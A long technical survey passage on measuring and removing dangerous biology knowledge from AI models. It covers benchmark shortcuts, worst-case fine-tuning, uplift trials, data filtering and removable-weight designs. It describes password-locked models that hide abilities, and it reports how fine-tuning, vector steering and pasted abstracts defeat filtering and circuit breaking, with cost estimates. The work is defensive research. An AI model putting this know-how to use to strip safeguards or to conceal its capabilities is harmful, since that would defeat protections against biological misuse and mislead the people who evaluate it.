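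The team made two corrected subsets. For the first, they gave three other models the options without the questions. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the right option for 405 questions. Removing those left 868 questions, the "robust" subset. For the second, they removed 197 questions that make sense only alongside their options, and scored the remaining 1,076 by the cloze method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for several open models.

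| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | Robust subset | Cloze subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The test format changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Llama scores higher than Tulu on every kind of multiple choice but lower on cloze. Gemma is 9 points ahead of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model on the robust subset and level with it on cloze. Of the two filtered models, the one with the stricter filter scores slightly lower on the full benchmark but slightly higher on the robust subset (34.7% against 33.9%).

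A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the robust subset, so the gap between them barely changed. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The robust subset is an improvement, but it probably still contains some shortcuts, because a question stays in if even one of the three models failed to guess it. It may also exclude some fair questions. If only one of four options is a true statement about viruses, a model can use real knowledge to choose it without seeing the question. Reporting robust and cloze scores together is safer than relying on either. (Researchers who edit knowledge out of models have a related worry, which is whether an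 erased fact returns when the question changes format.)

### Fine-tuning as a measurement

Fine-tuning is a more powerful form of elicitation than prompting because it changes the weights. The tester trains the model briefly on examples of the task and then tests it again. If performance improves sharply after very little training, the weights probably already contained the knowledge.

To test how well training brings out hidden abilities, researchers need a model with an ability they know exists but that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models in 2024 by training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability, and sometimes it also unlocked abilities hidden behind other passwords. When there were no demonstrations, rewarding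 the model for better answers often worked too.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to reach with circuit breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal activity when it processes chosen material. Clever prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on programming tasks, so a tester who relied on prompts would have missed it there. They concluded that testers should fine-tune whenever they can.

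Fine-tuning is an imperfect test of what a model already knows, because with enough data it also teaches the model new subjects, and the tester will mistake new knowledge for old. Donoway and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by limiting how much of the model could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A hundred parameters can't hold much new knowledge, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

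A simpler check is to fine-tune a second model that never learned the subject, as Lee and colleagues did with their English-only model. If both models improve at the same rate, the fine-tuning is teaching the subject rather than recovering knowledge the first model still had. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead left the answers out of the training text so that fine-tuning would not teach them.

Testers need to state how much training they used, whichever check they run. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on about half a million tokens per subject and keep the version with the lowest loss, a setup they describe as modelling a limited adversary. *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 600 times as many. It also reviewed ten earlier papers that used fine-tuning to recover dual-use biology, and found that the longest attack in each ranged from 8 to 3,000 training steps. A report that a safeguard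 resisted fine-tuning may therefore be accurate but justify little confidence if the test ran for only 8 steps.

### Testing the worst case before release

In its worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For biology, OpenAI gave the model tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into practice systems.

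Even o3, which outperformed the fine-tuned model, was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" in both subjects. The fine-tuned gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Their reliability depends on how thorough the fine-tuning was, and *Deep Ignorance* notes that OpenAI didn't report how many examples or training steps it used. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a determined attacker could have raised the model's capabilities much further.

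More recent testing has included versions of closed models without safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio an unreleased "railfree" variant with no biological safeguards in or around the model. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, shared preliminary findings with OpenAI four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological capability compared with earlier models, and no distinct jump.

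Safeguards can lead outside evaluators to mistake a refusal for ignorance, and a variant like this makes that less likely. But it shows the capabilities that OpenAI trained into the model, whereas worst-case fine-tuning estimates what an attacker could add. That estimate matters most for open weights, though it would also matter for Astra if someone stole its weights.

### Compute ratio and compute slowdown

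Benchmarks are too hard for small experimental models, so researchers often measure next-token loss instead. The trouble is that a difference in loss is hard to interpret. Early in training, loss falls quickly, and later the same improvement can take most of the run. Roland and colleagues convert loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data, and measure its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve $L_i(s)$ that gives the baseline's loss on subject $i$ after $s$ steps. Running the curve backwards gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. The compute ratio of a model $\mathcal{M}$ on subject $i$ is

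$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{t_i(\mathcal{M})}{t_i(\mathcal{B})}$$

where $t_i(\mathcal{M})$ is the step at which the fitted curve reaches $\mathcal{M}$'s loss on the subject, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the fully trained baseline. The ratio is the share of the baseline's training after which the baseline performed as well as $\mathcal{M}$.

Take an invented baseline whose loss after $s$ steps is $2 + 4s^{-0.25}$, and which trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 2.4. Suppose an edited model has a loss of 2.5 on virology. The matching step satisfies

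$$2 + 4s^{-0.25} = 2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s^{0.25} = 8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 4{,}096$$

and the compute ratio is $4{,}096 / 10{,}000 \approx 0.41$. A loss only 0.1 higher than the baseline's is therefore equivalent to undoing 59% of its training on this measure. A loss of 3 would match step 256, for a ratio of about 0.03.

The constant 2 in this example is a floor that the loss never goes below. The curves that Roland and colleagues fit have no floor:

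$$L_i(s) = A_i\,(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

The constants $A_i$, $s_{0,i}$ and $\alpha_i$ come from fitting the curve to the baseline's measurements. Without a floor, every positive loss corresponds to some number of steps, and a model that does better than the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

Rathi and Radford report the inverse ratio, as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model matches an ordinary model that used a thirtieth of the computing power, the slowdown is 30. In the invented example it would be $1/0.41$, or about 2.4. For their largest models, removing documents gave a slowdown of about 30 on medicine and removing tokens gave one of more than 7,000, equivalent to ratios of roughly 0.03 and 0.0001. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Roland and colleagues', because Rathi and Radford compare filtered models with a series of ordinary models of different sizes, while Roland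 and colleagues use one baseline at different points in its training.

It is more useful to compare a compute ratio of 0.41 with the ratio of a model that never trained on virology than with zero. Much of the loss on any text comes from grammar and common words, which a model can learn elsewhere, so the ratio doesn't mean that the model has learned 41% of virology. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with children's stories, a model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, so 0.65 was roughly the ratio for complete removal.

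Loss can also make a particular method look more effective than it is. One of Rathi and Radford's filters lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. They warn that this acts directly on what loss measures, so they also tested their largest models with questions.

### Uplift

All these tests measure the model on its own. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study human performance use the term for any improvement, while AI safety researchers usually mean an increase in risky capability. The document recommends stating which system a trial tested, who took part, what outcome it measured and what alternative it compared the system against.

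What a model is compared with matters because dangerous information is often public already. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet search. Its 527 participants, who had little or no training in the relevant science, were asked to plan simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in writing. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the result. Experts rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which had involved the model.

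The researchers decided in advance that the model would count as providing material uplift if it improved novices' plans over those made with internet search by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10% of the rating scale. This had to hold both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, although experts judged some of the model's instructions to be at expert level in every domain, including 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones.

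Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings of success are estimates. Before wider release, Amazon updated its content moderation and added training data that targeted the radiological problem. The revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds, which shows that users got less help but not whether the knowledge was still in the weights.

Effects have been much larger on other tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, on biology problems that people can solve at a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Such a trial can therefore underestimate what a more skilful user would gain.

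Laboratory work is harder. In the virology trial described earlier, from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received goals without instructions. Models did not clearly raise the share who completed the core sequence, but participants with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

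One explanation for the weak result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. If that was the main obstacle, removing written knowledge from a model would achieve little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had also given bad advice. It looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them.

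According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who ordered materials had ordered the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Laboratory skill therefore looked like the bottleneck, but many people had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and 4 more used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step was therefore up to 41%, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

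The reanalysis also roughly indicates what removing a capability might achieve. The 2025 models were poor at choosing DNA pieces, and nearly half the people who relied on them and got as far as ordering materials used the wrong pieces. Some would probably have failed later anyway, and others might have found the answer elsewhere. Still, a gap in a model's knowledge at a crucial step can stop a novice, even one with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to try.

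## Filtering dual-use text out of pretraining data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning a subject such as virology is to remove the relevant text before pretraining, which researchers call data filtering. A perfect filter would produce a model like the English-only one in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which had no Korean to recover. Real filters miss some of the targeted text and remove some harmless text. Even if a filter removes all the targeted text, the model may still learn the subject from related text, later fine-tuning or a user's prompt.

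The most detailed public test of filtering on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, which researchers at EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published in August 2025. They tried to keep a model from learning the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark covers.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The main collection they filtered held about 410 million web documents, too many to run a large model on each one. They started with a keyword list, which takes almost no compute to check. To build it, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP forget set, and then to classify each term as relevant to biological risk or not. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The remaining 6,178 terms include "filoviruses" (the family that contains Ebola), but also "memory B cells", "inactivated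 vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. The other 8.4% or so go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge. The team trained the classifier on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. Most of the documents that experts had labelled as containing this knowledge were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other forms. The classifier removes a document if its estimate for any part exceeds about 1%, so it removes most doubtful cases.

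Building and running both stages took 0.83% of the compute used to train one of the models. The share is small because the classifier reads only the documents that the keyword list flags.

The team also used the keyword list alone, removing every document it flagged. They call this the strong filter because it removes more. The difference is clearest in the last part of training, which uses a smaller collection with more scientific text. There the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the two stages together removed 4.96%, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the list flagged.

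### Why an accurate filter removes so much harmless text

Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 are targets. A filter catches 95% of the targets (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless documents (its false-positive rate). It removes 950 targets and misses 50. It also removes 2% of the 999,000 harmless documents, or 19,980, so fewer than one in twenty of the documents it removes are targets.

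The share of removed documents that really are targets is the filter's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of targets in the collection, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

When targets make up 0.1% of the collection ($\pi = 0.001$), the filter's precision is 4.5%. If they made up 36%, the same filter would have a precision of 96%. A filter can therefore have high precision on a test set with many targets even if most of the text it removes from web data is harmless.

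The errors are not spread evenly across the collection. A filter for dangerous virology rarely flags recipes or football reports, but it often flags immunology. Losing 2% of the collection may not matter much, since a developer can usually replace it with other text. But if the collection had 50,000 harmless biology documents and all 19,980 errors fell among them, the filter would remove 40% of the harmless biology, which is the boundary knowledge a developer would most like to protect.

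A second stage can greatly reduce the number of harmless documents removed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier checks the 20,930 flagged documents, correctly confirming 98% of the targets and wrongly confirming 5% of the rest. The two stages together then remove 931 targets and 999 harmless documents. Compared with the first stage alone, the developer keeps almost 19,000 more harmless documents and misses 19 more targets. The classifier can't catch the 50 targets that the first stage missed, because it checks only flagged documents, so the first stage needs high recall even if its precision is poor.

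The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list fits this pattern. More than a third of the documents in its test set were targets. The list caught 98% of the targets, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Its precision on the web could be lower because targets are rarer there, although the harmless documents in the test, many of them biology papers, were also unusually hard to tell apart from targets.

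Another of the team's filters gives a rough idea of the keyword list's real precision. When the classifier removed a document only if its estimate exceeded 50%, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the main collection. If that is close to the true share of targets, the keyword list alone removes about eight harmless documents for every target. The classifier also makes mistakes, so this ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

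### What the filtered models knew

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, so a filtered model was not weaker because of less training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first column is for the cloze questions from WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%. The last column averages MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with three tests of common sense and reading.

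| Filter | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Keyword list throughout | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last part | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

All three filters lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing. Scores on the robust multiple-choice questions also fell but stayed above guessing.

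General ability barely changed. Two of the filtered models average higher than the unfiltered one, but most of that gain comes from one reading test, on which scores varied by 7 points between models. Without that test, the model with the classifier added for the last part of training averages 59.2% and the unfiltered one 59.0%. The team also tested high-school and college biology, as harmless knowledge close to the target, and describes the effects on general capabilities as minor. Neither exam measures whether a filtered model is still useful to a working virologist, who needs much of what the filter removed.

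The models are also weak by current standards. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, when the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, and never trained the models to act as chatbots or agents. A stronger model could lose more biology knowledge to filtering and might also make better use of text that a filter missed.

### How well the gap survives fine-tuning

To test whether the gap would last, the team fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, by more than a factor of ten. The comparison included circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, with and without extra training against attempts to restore the knowledge.

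The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on harmless text, which a company might do to adapt an open model to its own documents. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology, because their weights held no such knowledge for the training to restore.

One attack altered the vectors inside the model while it answered, without changing the weights. It was surprisingly effective against filtering on multiple-choice questions, where circuit breaking combined with the extra training held up better. It was less effective under cloze scoring, and the team suspects that it had made the models good at guessing multiple-choice answers.

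*Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard costs under $100 at current chip rental prices. That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that obtaining the text could be the real obstacle, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

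I doubt that collecting the text would be much of an obstacle for an attacker where the material consists of published papers, as the forget set does. The attacker needs only text that teaches the subject, not the expert-written questions that researchers use to measure the result. Unpublished laboratory know-how would be much harder to collect, though a model trained on public text may not have learned it anyway.

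The team tried to make relearning harder by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways. One version replaced technical details with wrong ones that a non-expert would find plausible. The other replaced facts about dangerous organisms with high-school cell biology, which made the text close to nonsense. They then mixed these documents into the last part of training.

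This mostly failed. The models were perhaps slightly slower to relearn the subject, as measured by multiple-choice tests, but on other tests the false documents often raised their scores. The team suggests this happened because the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess. The rewriting also changed each document separately, so the falsehoods didn't form a consistent account that a model could learn in place of the truth. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic did implant false beliefs, so better-designed documents might work.

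### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

Many leading developers say they filter dangerous text, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none of them described their methods. In the same month as that paper, Anthropic researchers published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest.

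They compared six kinds of classifier, using documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to harmful and harmless questions. Asking Sonnet to judge the documents worked best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, that scored 0.94.

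With the filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would score:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

Both descriptions are correct, but "33%" can easily mislead. The filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and that advantage was small to begin with. Scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and harmless natural science did not drop significantly. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can work selectively, but not that it can make a capable model unhelpful to someone who wants a weapon.

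The most useful result from Chen and colleagues may be the failure of a two-step filter that added the Sonnet classifier to the small one. The resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without any filtering, even though Sonnet had done best in the comparison. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote for the test. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's score alone and has to train a model on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning would restore what their filter removed.

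### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents also removes useful material, which often shares a page with dangerous material. It misses short passages too, and models can learn from those. In 2019, Radford found that OpenAI's GPT-2 had learned some basic French from a few French phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford measured the problem for medicine, their proxy domain. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Filtering by document therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left many medical passages.

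The researchers chose medicine as the subject to filter out because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, and they chose biology as the neighbouring subject that the models should keep. The line between the two was partly arbitrary. Virology, immunology and human physiology counted as medicine, while public health, psychiatry and non-medical genetics did not. A developer filtering out weapons-related text would have to make similar choices, with more at stake.

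Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and the word that shows which may come later in the sentence. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 9B. They had Claude models describe its features and sort the descriptions, which identified 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter".

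Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire collection would have taken too much compute, so the autoencoder labeled only a sample of about 8 million tokens. These labels were used to train a classifier built on a small model, with 224 million parameters, that reads text both forwards and backwards. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web documents, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model. Half of the small model's training text had been medical research, which seems to have helped.

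A developer can use these labels in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens on the page but never trains the model to predict them. Token removal also hides them, by putting a placeholder where each one stood. For one passage, the loss in both cases is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i m_i \log P(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i};\, \theta), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_i \text{ is medical} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

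Under loss masking, the context $\tilde{x}_{<i}$ is the unmodified text before token $i$. Under removal, placeholders replace the medical tokens in that text. For example, in the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter after lunch", masking means the model isn't trained to predict "insert the catheter". The phrase is still in the context when the model predicts "after lunch", however, so the model may learn something about catheters from it. Removal prevents this, but the model then has to process a sentence with missing words.

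Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In their largest models, removing tokens caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for filtering documents. Both slowdowns grew with model size. Filtered models still improve at medicine as they get larger, because general knowledge helps them predict medical text, but unfiltered models improve much faster.

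Rathi and Radford also compared the filters' side effects in 521-million-parameter models, varying how much text each filter removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical capability, token filtering reduced biology capability less than document filtering did. On multiple-choice tests, the token-filtered models were still slightly worse at biology, but no worse in subjects further from medicine.

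Errors in the labels matter a great deal. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model can then learn most harmless subjects from the text that remains. That uses up a lot of text and computing power, and performance on the harmless subjects still suffers. (Targets that carry no label at all are a separate problem, which methods that place knowledge in removable parts try to address.)

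Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the last part of training, where the best scientific text often appears, will therefore lose most of the benefit.

A 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model knows at release, not how much longer relearning takes. To measure durability, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, and compared them with a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed with the unlearning method RMU. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The document filter's small advantage contrasts with the result in *Deep Ignorance*, though the subjects, filters and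 baseline methods all differ.

### Whether an ignorant model can still refuse

Developers usually want a filtered model to decline dangerous questions rather than make up answers, but earlier studies gave reason to doubt that it could. Models trained on data with toxic language removed were sometimes harder to control, perhaps because they had seen too little toxic language to recognise it.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

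Their explanation is that the model with token removal has never trained on medical words, so it only needs to separate the familiar from the unfamiliar. Toxic language is different because it mostly consists of ordinary words the model has seen in other contexts. As this explanation predicts, small token-filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore struggle to make such a model discuss one and refuse the other.

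*Deep Ignorance* makes a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model needs precise facts to explain how a virus spreads, and those facts come from a small share of its training text, but it needs no special facts to be insulting or to comply with a harmful request. The paper tests this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning that taught it to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to persuade with a prompt full of examples. Filtering seems suited to removing expert knowledge but poorly suited to preventing bad behaviour in general, although two small models are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

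### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new molecules, and developers usually release the weights. Filtering the training data is the most common safeguard for these models. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, but its developers left out viruses that can infect human cells. They also excluded the viruses of all other eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed viral sequences and certain dangerous agents.

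Filtering should be much easier for biological sequences than for web text. Biological databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from, so a developer can look up which sequences are viral. If filtering fails here, bad labels are probably not the main reason.

Leaving out the viruses made Evo 2 worse at predicting them. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo this. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on all but one of the virus species in a genus and tested it on the remaining species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the unseen species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on.

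Generalising to more distant relatives was harder. With a whole genus held back, 1,000 steps of training on the rest of its family improved prediction by about 20% in one family, still short of the level for harmless DNA. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of a virus, but not on the virus itself.

The study also tested a more practical ability, predicting how mutations affect a virus. The score is a rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both rank the mutations in the same order. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained on viruses. Neither correlation is strong, so even the model trained on viruses wasn't very good at the task.

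In a further test, Wei and colleagues used the vectors inside Evo 2 without fine-tuning the model, fitting a linear formula to predict the effects of mutations from them. This did about as well as the model that had trained on viruses. They fitted the formula using several thousand laboratory measurements of viral mutations, so the vectors alone were not enough. Still, Evo 2 contained useful information about viruses it had not been trained on, presumably because viral genes follow many of the same rules as other genes.

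It is hard to say how much capability Evo 2's filter removed, because nobody has an unfiltered version to compare it with. To make that comparison possible, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the effect grew with model size. When predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

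Most of the filter's effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the largest model, they accounted for about 77% of the loss in predicting viral sequences. One reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had the most room to fall. On mutations in the family that includes influenza, the filter lowered the correlation by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average for all viruses would wrongly think that the filter had removed the model's knowledge of influenza.

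Fine-tuning on the missing viruses then restored almost all of the lost capability, using at most about $80 of computing even for the largest model. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, pretraining that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations), while recovery took 14 to 24, less than half a percent as much. Larger models took more computing to restore. The restored models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viruses.

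These models had never been trained on viral proteins, so fine-tuning taught them something new rather than recovering hidden knowledge. It was cheap because they had already learned about proteins in general. That puts a rough limit on what removal can achieve. Even perfect unlearning would only return a model to the state of never having seen the data, and in this case someone with $80 and a public database could then fine-tune it to add the missing knowledge. Removal may work better for language models, since written expertise is harder to collect than viral sequences. But the same reasoning applies wherever a model that has learned harmless subjects needs little further training to learn a dangerous one.

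### Knowledge from the prompt or from reasoning

The main objection to filtering is that a model can use information it didn't learn in training. A user can paste a paper into the prompt, and an AI agent can search the web for one. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

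The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version. This is a serious weakness of filtering, but the test was easy by design. The team had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract, which takes little more than reading ability. The test doesn't show that a filtered model could read ten virology papers and work out why an experiment had failed, which probably depends much more on background knowledge.

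Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of harmful material regardless of its source. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against prompts with worked examples and the attack on internal vectors. The two defences complement each other because filtering limits what fine-tuning can restore, while circuit breaking limits how a model uses text in its prompt.

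The team then combined the attacks, fine-tuning the models on dangerous biology and also giving them the abstracts, as anyone with the weights can do. Every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. Fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking, and the abstracts in the prompt supplied what the filter had removed.

The team replies that filtering should be one layer among several. They also argue that where a search tool could find the dangerous text, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is true of retrieving a fact, but it is less convincing when the model explains a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone. Such explanations are much of what makes language models useful to novices.

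For a closed model, this weakness can be useful, because a developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use papers only when a trusted scientist is using it. The developer would then have to control what the model can read. Filtering might add little if those controls work, so the best argument for it is that it limits the damage when they fail, for example if someone steals the weights.

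A capable model might also infer what the filter removed, since scientists once discovered all of it from more basic knowledge that the model still has. Barez and colleagues' worry about models recombining harmless facts therefore applies to filtering as much as to unlearning. Evo 2 showed a mild form of this when what it learned from other organisms carried over to viruses that were not in its training data. But transferring general patterns to a related sequence is a much smaller step than reconstructing a laboratory procedure, where many details come from trial and error and don't follow from any theory.

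None of these experiments used a model that could reason nearly as well as the best models of late 2026. In models of up to a few billion parameters, the largest tested, filtering generally removed more of the targeted capability as model size increased. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much stronger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through the filter or from a handful of examples in its prompt. They think filtering would still be worth doing then, because a monitoring system has more to detect when a model must work through a dangerous problem in writing than when it answers from memory.

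## Training dual-use knowledge into removable parts of the model

Filtering dual-use text out of the training data produces a single model with fixed capabilities. A virology laboratory that needs the missing knowledge would have to wait for a second training run, and whatever the model learns from dangerous text the filter misses spreads throughout the weights. Several research groups therefore keep the dual-use text and try to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and keep them in the version for vetted users.

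Developers who train knowledge of a subject into a removable part of the model choose that part before training, so they don't have to search for the knowledge afterward. Researchers who have searched ordinary trained models for the weights that hold a subject have mostly been disappointed.

### Gradient routing

During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient of the loss for each weight, starting at the output and working backwards through the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, showed how to control which weights a given passage can change. They multiply the gradients by a mask on the way back:

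$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

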